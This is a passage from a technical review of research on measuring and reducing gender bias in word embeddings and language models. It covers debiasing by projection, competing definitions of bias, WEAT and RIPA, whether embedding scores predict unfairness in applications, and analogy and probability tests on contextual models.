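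A little algebra shows why so much survives. Take two neutral words whose unit-length vectors have cosine c and gender components g₁ and g₂. After the program removes those components and rescales the vectors, their cosine is

(c − g₁g₂) / √[(1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²)].

Here are some invented values, with negative components for words that lean female:

| Pair | Gender components | Cosine before | Cosine after |
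|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| nurse, captain | −0.3, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

*Nurse* is now exactly neutral, but it is still twice as close to *receptionist* as to *captain*. *Nurse* and *receptionist* both appear in text near words like *clinic* and *appointment*, and removing a gender direction does not remove the similarity that comes from those shared contexts. The gender components in this example are unusually large. The average size for occupations in the Google News vectors is 0.08. For two words with components of that size, the product g₁g₂ is 0.0064, so removing the gender direction hardly changes their similarity.

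Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by counting how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female. They correlated this count with the word's own original lean. The correlation fell from 0.741 before debiasing to 0.686 after hard debiasing, and from 0.747 to 0.606 for occupations alone.

They also repeated three WEAT comparisons using first names for the male and female lists, because debiasing had already dealt with words like *girl* and *brother*. Both debiased embeddings still associated male names with career, mathematics and science words, and female names with family and arts words. All six results were statistically significant, though the science and arts comparison was only barely significant in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047). An embedding can therefore have a WEAT score near zero for *he* and *she* and still show a clear association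 for *John* and *Amy*.

They call gendered analogies "party tricks" and worry more about practical uses, such as a program that screens CVs. If past decisions went against applicants whose CVs contained one stereotypically female word, the program could also mark down CVs containing words close to it in the embedding, even without seeing an applicant's gender.

The clusters may overstate how much of the remaining bias is stereotype. In the Google News vectors, the most male-leaning words included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female-leaning included *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*. Many of these are just words about sport, clothes or babies. Any useful embedding will put *rookie* near *training camp*, so no method could bring the clustering down to 50% without damaging ordinary meaning. Some later methods weaken the clusters. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports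 less distinct gender groups, and GBDD, a method from Lauscher and colleagues, cut accuracy to about 60% on their English test, although the groups there were science and art words, which people may want to keep apart.

### When projection is provably enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend projection using a different definition of bias. They treat an embedding as a compressed table M of co-occurrence statistics, with a row for each word and a column for each context word. They call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if the entries M(w, x) and M(w, y) are equal. For example, *door* is unbiased with respect to *male* and *female* if its entries for those two words are the same.

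Their proof is short:

1. If the vectors fit the table exactly, each entry is the inner product of a word's main vector and the context word's neighbour vector. The condition for being unbiased is then w · (x′ − y′) = 0, where x′ and y′ are the neighbour vectors of x and y.
2. Assume that every neighbour vector is the main vector multiplied by the same constant λ. Then x′ − y′ = λ(x − y).
3. Projection makes w perpendicular to x − y, so the inner product in step 1 is zero.

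The debiased vectors are thus the ones that would come from a corpus in which w has the same association with x as with y. As the first section explained, this guarantee holds only if the vectors keep their original lengths and every chosen offset is removed. Hard debiasing as published in 2016 meets neither condition.

The theorem applies only to the columns for the chosen pairs. The entry for *nurse* and *receptionist* changes by no more than the small product of gender components in the example above. A corpus can therefore fully meet this definition of unbiased between *he* and *she* and still mention nurses alongside receptionists and caregivers, so it can fail Gonen and Goldberg's definition.

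Gonen and Goldberg conclude that debiasing mostly hides bias, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues call projection provably effective. They disagree mostly because they define bias differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues define it as a relation between a word and a list of gendered pairs. This definition does not distinguish stereotype from meaning, so *queen* counts as biased too. Gonen and Goldberg's definition also includes relations among words that nobody would put on a list of gendered pairs.

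One remaining factual disagreement is over why words still cluster. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a handful of pairs does not cover all of gender, in which case more pairs might help. But *nurse* and *receptionist* resemble each other because of contexts such as clinics, and adding *policeman* and *policewoman* would probably do little to reduce that resemblance. Neither paper tested whether more pairs help by removing the full set of offsets from unscaled vectors and then clustering the words.

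### The case against WEAT and a proposed replacement

WEAT uses cosines, which divide by the lengths of the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that this can make a word look biased when it is unbiased by their definition. Suppose that w has an inner product of 2 with both x and y, and that the lengths of w, x and y are 2, 4 and 5. The cosines are then 0.25 with x and 0.20 with y, so w seems more closely associated with x. A vector's length depends on how frequent its word is, so the problem arises whenever x and y differ in frequency. They acknowledge that pairs like *man* and *woman* usually have similar frequencies. The same can't be assumed of pleasant and unpleasant words.

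Their other objection is that with one word in each list, WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the association. *Door* comes out as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, and as more female when they are *man* and *woman*. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5 and is meaningless, though they describe such results, with p-values of 0, as highly significant. With the usual eight words per list, these problems don't necessarily arise, and the examples don't show how much WEAT exaggerates associations in lists of that length.

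Their replacement is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a word w and a single pair (x, y) it is

β(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖.

When there are several word pairs, RIPA replaces the single offset with the main direction among their offsets. It resembles the 2016 gender component but keeps the word vector at its original length. The gender leans of *nurse* and *doctor* in the first section are RIPA scores.

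Those scores showed that training amplifies the gender lean of stereotyped words, and that it amplifies the lean of words gendered by definition, such as *queen* and *dad*, even more. For 164 words of the second kind, the average size of the lean rose from 0.231 in the corpus to 0.522 in the embedding, so the amplification is not limited to stereotypes.

RIPA has no significance test because an association is more reliable when the words occur together more often, and the vectors alone do not record how often they do.

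Ethayarajh and colleagues also used RIPA to decide which words to debias. They computed one direction from pairs such as *man* and *woman* and another from stereotyped pairs such as *doctor* and *midwife*, and debiased a word only if it aligned more closely with the stereotyped direction. Among strongly gendered analogies, 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived. With the word list from 2016, the figures were 16.5% and 80.0%. The test may overstate how well the new method works, because one of the method's two directions also came from stereotyped analogies.

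RIPA's inventors expected that using *king* and *queen* to define the direction would hardly matter, but the reversals that Zhang and colleagues found for occupations contradict this. Zhang and colleagues also checked RIPA, the cosine measures and the neighbour-based measure against words with an expected gender: 26 animal names such as *lioness*, and 58 trait words that a 1974 psychological questionnaire classes as masculine or feminine. Average agreement (kappa) with the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With *woman* and *man* as the base pair, the neighbour-based measure classed *bull* as female and *compassionate* as male. A single word's score is weak evidence on any of these measures.

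### Do embedding scores predict unfair applications?

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested debiased vectors in a program that read 397,340 online biographies and predicted which of 28 occupations each person had. To measure fairness, they compared how often the program correctly identified women and men in the same occupation, such as female and male surgeons, and averaged the size of the gap over all occupations. They also trained a classifier to predict gender from the program's internal summary of each biography.

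| Version | Correct occupations | Gender gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased vectors | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Every word debiased | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the program less fair. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small, erratic gender components partly masked the clear signal from words such as *she* and *his*. Hard debiasing removes the gender components of neutral words but keeps those of gendered words, so the program can detect a person's gender more easily. Debiasing every word removes both, and that version also made the vectors of paired words identical. Projecting every word without this last step left a gap of 0.103, wider than the original. The paper gives no error ranges,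 so the smaller differences may be noise.

In the pronoun test of Zhao and colleagues, hard debiasing roughly halved the gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. The same debiased vectors, which score well on analogy tests, can evidently help in one application and do harm in another.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested more broadly whether WEAT tracks unfairness at all. They made some word2vec and fastText embeddings less biased and others more biased, either by dropping stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training corpus or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They left out methods that remove a gender direction because they expected these to change WEAT scores without changing much downstream, for the reason Gonen and Goldberg had given.

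Each embedding went into a program for one of two tasks. One was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, in English sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The other was to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers then compared WEAT with the difference in precision or recall between groups. (Precision is the share of a program's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.)

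No relationship between WEAT and unfairness held across all conditions. On the pronoun task, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with unfairness for word2vec but none for fastText. English hate speech showed no overall pattern, but the difference in recall between groups tended to rise with WEAT when the researchers had altered the finished vectors and to fall when they had altered the corpus. Spanish showed no overall positive correlation for bias against women or against migrants. Results also differed between unaltered embeddings of the same English tweets. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The paper presents these results as scatterplots and gives no coefficients.

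Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two sides had measured different biases. The WEAT lists concern mathematics, science, careers and the arts, whereas the pronoun sentences concern jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the test data of each application. These are the rank correlations between WEAT and unfairness, over both embedding methods and all the measures of unfairness:

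| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Words taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, by race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For pronouns, the correlation goes from none to very strong when the words are matched. But the design favours this result, because in the matched condition Katô and Miyao also used the task's own words to alter the embeddings. Moving *physician* closer to *he* both raises WEAT and pushes the program towards the stereotype. The result shows that WEAT can track a deliberate change to particular words, but not that it can rank embeddings that differ for other reasons, such as their corpora.

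Matching did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than the words in it, so a measure of individual words may miss what makes it hateful. They also warn against treating a WEAT score of 0 as safe, since at that score the pronoun program's accuracy (F1 score) still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

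A lower BAT or SemBias score is even weaker evidence that an application has become less biased, because these studies tested WEAT and not analogies. The sensible check is to run the application with the old and new vectors and compare its errors for each group.

Research on language models, which use a word's context, is similarly divided. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a correlation between an internal measure of bias and unfairness disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed the internal measure on a different dataset. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight current models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then assess otherwise identical candidates with those surnames. Most models strongly associated certain surnames with the elite, but in five of the eight the effect on decisions was demonstrably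 tiny. The strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect (r = 0.20), although with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

By contrast, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for the model and the task and found that bias can carry over from one to the other. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give *women* and *men* more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. The models' decisions on credit and employment data then became fairer in most settings. This is good evidence that changing associations can help, but it covers only one method and doesn't establish the value of association scores in general.

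An average score can also fall without any reduction in bias. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that all ten models tested had lower average stereotype scores in seven other languages than in English, but their scores on individual items were as far from neutral as in English.

### Do the scores track facts about society?

An embedding score may reveal something about the people who wrote the text even if it is a poor guide to how software using the embedding behaves. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared embeddings trained on tweets from 2018 with official statistics.

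The researchers collected English tweets from 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.) and trained a separate word2vec embedding for each place. They averaged the vectors of female words and of male words, took the difference as a gender direction, and measured how far themed lists of words leaned along it. Then they compared the leans with 18 international and 5 US measures of inequality between men and women. R² is the share of the variation between places that the lean accounts for:

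| Word list | Statistic | R² | Where the words lean more female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pay, US | 0.51 | Women earn less relative to men |
| Crime | State legislators, US | 0.42 | Fewer legislators are women |
| Persistence | Exercise, US | 0.41 | The gap in exercise is smaller |
| Science and alumni | Mathematics and computing degrees, US | 0.28 | Women earn more of the degrees |
| Government | Political power, 99 countries | 0.28 | Women have more political power |

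No list of random words had an R² above 0.09, so the stronger results are unlikely to be accidents. They are probably somewhat inflated, though, because the program used a fifth of the places to choose the most useful words in each list and then computed R² on all the places, including that fifth. The tables also cover about 200 combinations of list and statistic, so an R² near 0.1 is weak evidence. The results also depend on the embedding method. In a comparison that used every region to choose the words, threat words accounted for 61% of the variation in pay with word2vec's skip-gram variant but only 30% with GloVe.

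The tweets are also a skewed sample. They leave out everyone who doesn't use Twitter or doesn't write in English, which is most people in many of the 99 countries. The correlations also don't establish causes. Friedman and colleagues read the result for threat words as consistent with a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but differences between states in industry, age or religion could produce the same pattern.

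Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge software but still recommend it for this kind of descriptive work, which requires embeddings that have not been debiased. Debiasing deliberately loosens the connection between the vectors and the text, so a low score afterwards is not evidence that the writers or their society treat men and women more equally.

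## Applying analogy tests to contextual and large language models

Every embedding discussed so far stores one vector per word. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and later large language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so *nurse* has one vector in "The nurse was tired" and another in "She trained as a nurse". An analogy query needs a single vector for each of its three words and for every candidate answer, so *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) calls the analogy task inapplicable to such models. Instead, it has BERT fill in the blank in sentences like "___ is a programmer" and compares the probabilities of *he* and *she*, after correcting for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is also blank.

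Other researchers kept the analogies. Some found ways to give each word a single vector, and others gave the model the analogy as text.

### Getting one vector per word

A tester can average a word's vectors over several sentences. The average reflects how those sentences typically use the word, so it depends on their source. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) used five sentences written by GPT-4 for each word in a set of ordinary analogies. In a bias test, such sentences could introduce GPT-4's own stereotypes. If all five sentences about a nurse contain *she*, the average will reflect the pronoun as well as the noun. An average also hides how much the vectors vary. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), described in the survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), extends WEAT to many contexts and uses a statistical model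 that allows for this variation to combine the results.

Another option is to put every word into the same sentence. An earlier extension of WEAT, the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), uses templates that produce sentences like "This is a friend" and "This is Katie". The vectors then reflect the template as well as the word. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier shows significant bias on one template, but rewording the template without changing its content leads to a different conclusion.

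Language models also contain a table of fixed vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), which they start from before taking context into account. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the table from GPT-2, along with eleven other models, to score how male or female a term is. All the tests for static embeddings can run on such a table, but the results don't reflect anything the model's later layers do. For words made of several tokens, the study averages the tokens' vectors, but if a model splits *homemaker* into *home* and *maker*, the average may poorly represent the whole word.

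The table also may not represent gender as a simple scale from male to female. In Qwen's table, the *woman* and *female* components that *ICA Lens* found in *queen* also appear in *actress*, whereas the main components of *king* and *actor* concern other things. The offset between *king* and *queen*, or between *actor* and *actress*, may therefore consist largely of components that only the female word has.

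### How much the method matters

Mickus, Calò and colleagues (2023), in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, compared several of these options. They adapted BATS, an English set of forty relations, for Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish. One relation pairs male and female words, such as French *roi* (king) and *reine* (queen), but the set does not test stereotypes. Many questions have more than one accepted answer.

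The contextual model was mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. The researchers obtained vectors for 3CosAdd either by running each word through the model alone or by averaging the word's vectors from the first ten sentences containing it in a web corpus. They also wrote the analogy out as a sentence and had mBERT fill in the last word. In English, the best accuracy was 13.4% for words alone and 22.3% for ten-sentence averages, though averages from the input layers reached only 11.8%.

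The written analogies gave 17.4% without quotation marks around the words and 25.0% with them. These figures are somewhat flattering because the sentence contained one blank for each token of the correct answer, which gave away its length. Here are the English results by type of relation, with two static embeddings and two trained linguists for comparison:

| Method | Inflection | Word formation | Facts | Word meaning | All |
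|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, 3CosAdd | 77.3% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 31.6% |
| word2vec, 3CosAdd | 50.0% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| mBERT, written, no quotation marks | 3.4% | 8.7% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 17.4% |
| mBERT, written, quotation marks | 13.6% | 25.0% | 39.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| Linguists (sample of questions) | 100% | 97% | 72% | 63% | 83% |

Written analogies and vector arithmetic measure different things. FastText does best on inflections such as plurals, where mBERT does badly, and mBERT does better on facts and word meanings. The models were also trained on different texts, so their total scores don't isolate the effect of context.

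Wording also had a large effect. Mickus and colleagues tried four German sentences that all express "a is to b as c is to d". Any two of them produced the same answer for only 26% to 46% of the questions with quotation marks, and 6% to 15% without. Adding quotation marks could also change which wording scored higher. On questions about facts, one wording scored 19.0% and another 8.2% without quotation marks, but with them the first scored 22.9% and the second 26.2%.

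If two equivalent sentences usually produce different words, a single bias query is weak evidence, whether the answer is stereotyped or harmless. Even the two English-speaking linguists gave the same answer only 67% of the time, and their questions, unlike bias queries, have accepted answers.

### Vector arithmetic inside a larger model

mBERT is small and old, but offsets also appear in larger models. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested Llama-2-7b on the analogy categories from the original word2vec work, including family words such as *uncle* and *aunt*. They put the same phrase before every word in a category, for example "She travelled to" before cities and countries, and took the vector at the last token.

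Feucht and colleagues suspected that information about spelling and grammar was obscuring meaning. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to the current position. They took the 80 heads that are best at copying a word's meaning and multiplied each vector by the sum of those heads' weight matrices. For analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, this raised accuracy from 47% with the raw vectors to 80%. It also improved the results for family words. The gain persisted with as few as 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

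These percentages are not comparable with the usual ones for static embeddings because the program chose only among words in the same category. It could also return the query words, and in some grammatical categories the wrong answers were often query words, as with 3CosAdd. The family words followed the phrase "Did you talk to her", which contains a female pronoun, and subtraction removes the pronoun's effect only if that effect is the same for *uncle* and *aunt*.

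A bias query on raw vectors could therefore miss a gender relation that appears only after a suitable transformation. It could also still falsely suggest a relation, because the answer may depend more on which words lie near the query words than on the vector offset. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares classical and newer embeddings and includes a nearest-neighbour control like Linzen's.

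SemBias, the four-way choice between gender pairs, has also been applied to contextual vectors, where it has a familiar weakness. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), hard debiasing and a related method score better on the test than the paper's own methods. The paper attributes this to the test's use of he − she, the direction both rival methods work on, and reports that they do less than its own methods to weaken the links among stereotyped words.

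### Putting the analogy to a chatbot

In *Mind vs. Mouth*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest successor to the programmer query. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 sentences such as "A are secretaries as B are CEOs" and asked the models to replace A and B with demographic groups. For each of ten pairs of occupations or activities, they collected 100 answers that mentioned gender, ten for each of ten wordings. For *homemaker* and *programmer*, 91 of the 100 answers from each model followed the stereotype. Across all ten pairs, the counts ranged from 83 to 100.

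The researchers then asked the same models whether their stereotyped sentences were right or wrong, and the models rejected nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues compare this to the difference between people's unconscious and stated biases. A simpler explanation is that the first task is to name groups that fit a pattern, while the second is to judge whether a sweeping statement is true. Someone who knows the stereotype and disagrees with it could give the same two answers.

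This test has a clearer baseline than vector arithmetic. If an answer puts men in one slot and women in the other, only two arrangements are possible, so choosing at random would give 50 stereotyped answers out of 100. But the researchers discarded answers that did not mention gender and did not report how many they discarded, so a model that rarely mentions gender could get the same score as one that always does. Both models are also long out of date, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test on their successors.

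Recent work on ordinary analogies gives another reason not to infer what a model's vectors contain from its text answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six models complete 846 analogies and asked people to rate the answers. They measured how nearly parallel the two offsets in each completed analogy were. More nearly parallel offsets predicted higher ratings, but the relationship was much stronger for GloVe vectors (standardised coefficient 0.193) than for the vectors of the four open models (0.033 to 0.094). A model can evidently produce a good analogy without a matching parallelogram in its own vectors, so a stereotyped text answer does not establish that the vectors contain a stereotyped offset.

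### When the sentence states the gender

With a contextual model, but not with a static embedding, a tester can state a person's gender in a sentence and see whether the vector for the person's occupation changes. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) did this in *Is She Even Relevant?* with a BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words.

They first collected vectors for gendered words in many contexts and trained a linear classifier to separate the male vectors from the female ones. The classifier was just over 92% accurate, and they used its direction as the gender direction. They then took 5,148 short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the occupation fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. It did in 82.5% of the sentences that fit the gender balance of the Dutch workforce, but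 in only 43.7% of those that went against it.

Many Dutch occupations have an unmarked form, historically male but now used for everyone, and a female form with a suffix, such as *verpleger* and *verpleegster* for *nurse*. Converting the accuracies into the share of occupation vectors on the female side makes the role of these forms clearer:

| Occupation word | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
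|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupation, unmarked | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female occupation, unmarked | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male occupation, female suffix | – | 83% |
| Mostly female occupation, female suffix | – | 97% |

For unmarked words, the gender of the subject made almost no difference. The result depended almost entirely on the occupation and its ending, so a template with *she* may produce much the same vector for *plumber* as one with *he*.

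The shares reflect only which side of zero each vector falls on, so the subject could have moved the vectors without changing their side. The published formula for the score also omits the classifier's intercept, a constant that sets the boundary, so zero may not be exactly the right dividing line. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their single direction mixes grammatical endings with stereotypes. The model was also trained on very little text by current standards, and larger models may make better use of the pronoun.

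### What bias researchers measure instead

No published study seems to have applied BAT itself to current language models or text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. This could be done by using a template or an average to get the 32 vectors for the science and art test. But each choice of template and layer can change how the gender words cluster, so each would need its own baseline.

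Tests of text-embedding models mostly use projections and similarities. In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) examined 19 of these models with sentences such as "This person's profession is nurse". Uriot found a direction for each of the concepts gender, age and wealth, then correlated words' positions along it with human ratings of the stereotypes. Models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark tended to have stronger biases (correlation 0.79). They also tended to represent the concepts better (0.76), which may explain part of the result, because a direction that barely captures gender cannot be used to detect much gender bias. Uriot treats a direction as unreliable if it separates the defining word pairs poorly. This check would suit any test of this kind.

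He also added sentences about gender to the passages. The models generally registered "This person is a woman" but had trouble with a statement that the person's gender was unknown. The first result doesn't contradict the Dutch one, because Uriot's vector covers the whole passage, including the word *woman*, whereas Klein and colleagues looked only at the occupation.

For recruitment software, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses 99,000 biographies to compute the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, and counts lower similarity as more bias. Interpreting that figure also requires the similarity among biographies of the same gender, since people in some professions may have more varied careers. The audit also measures whether a passage is closer to a stereotyped continuation than to an anti-stereotyped one. A score of zero on this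 second measure means no measured preference, whereas a score of 50% on BAT does not.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested behaviour by having models guess people's occupations from their biographies. The models were right more often when the gender suggested by the first name matched the stereotype for the job. The gender component of the name's vector gave some indication of this effect, though not consistently.

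The format of the question also matters. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) distinguishes prompts that make a model choose between groups, such as hiring Mary or James as a mathematics teacher, from prompts that ask about one group at a time. An analogy about men and women is of the first kind, so it can't show what a model would do with Mary's application alone. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) finds that gender bias scores shift with the type of task and with whether the prompt draws attention to gender.

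### Crossing groups with attributes

Many recent tests compare the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of the same sentence about another group. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, argue that one such pair is not enough. Their example uses Llama-3.1-8B and the average log-probability per token of what follows the word *Boys* or *Girls*. Higher values mean more probable text:

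| Continuation | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The model associates girls with being good at mathematics according to the first row alone, and with being bad at it according to the second. This happens because both continuations are more probable after *Girls*. Between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes in the study produced this kind of contradiction, depending on the model and the language.

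The remedy is to subtract one row from the other. For a group G, a comparison group G′, and log-probabilities x for the attribute and y for its opposite, the interaction score is

(x_G − x_G′) − (y_G − y_G′).

In the example, this is −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The result is positive, so *good*, relative to *bad*, is more strongly associated with boys than with girls. This is the familiar stereotype and the opposite of what the first row suggests.

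BAT's association contrast is also a difference between two differences, so it too cancels a general preference for one word. Unlike BAT, the interaction score has no threshold, keeps the size of the effect, and uses two attributes chosen to be opposites.

Positive and negative interaction scores would cancel if averaged over many stereotypes, so Stepanova and colleagues instead average mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. They first turn each pair of log-probabilities into the probability of the stereotyped attribute, q = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ). In the example, q is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, and the mutual information is about 0.001 bits out of a maximum of 1. This measure ignores direction, so a reversed stereotype counts as much as a familiar one. It also can't be negative, so accidental differences between sentences push the average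 above zero. It is better suited to comparing models or languages than to proving that a stereotype is present.

The study covers nine models and 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of four languages, with about ten paraphrases per stereotype. The researchers checked the method on facts with known answers, such as whether ovens are hot or cold, and the scores separated the two well. The rankings still depend on wording. When the researchers split each stereotype's paraphrases into two random halves, the rankings by mutual information correlated at 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Chinese. The method also works only for sentences in which the group comes before the attribute, and the researchers leave open whether the scores predict how a model behaves in an application.
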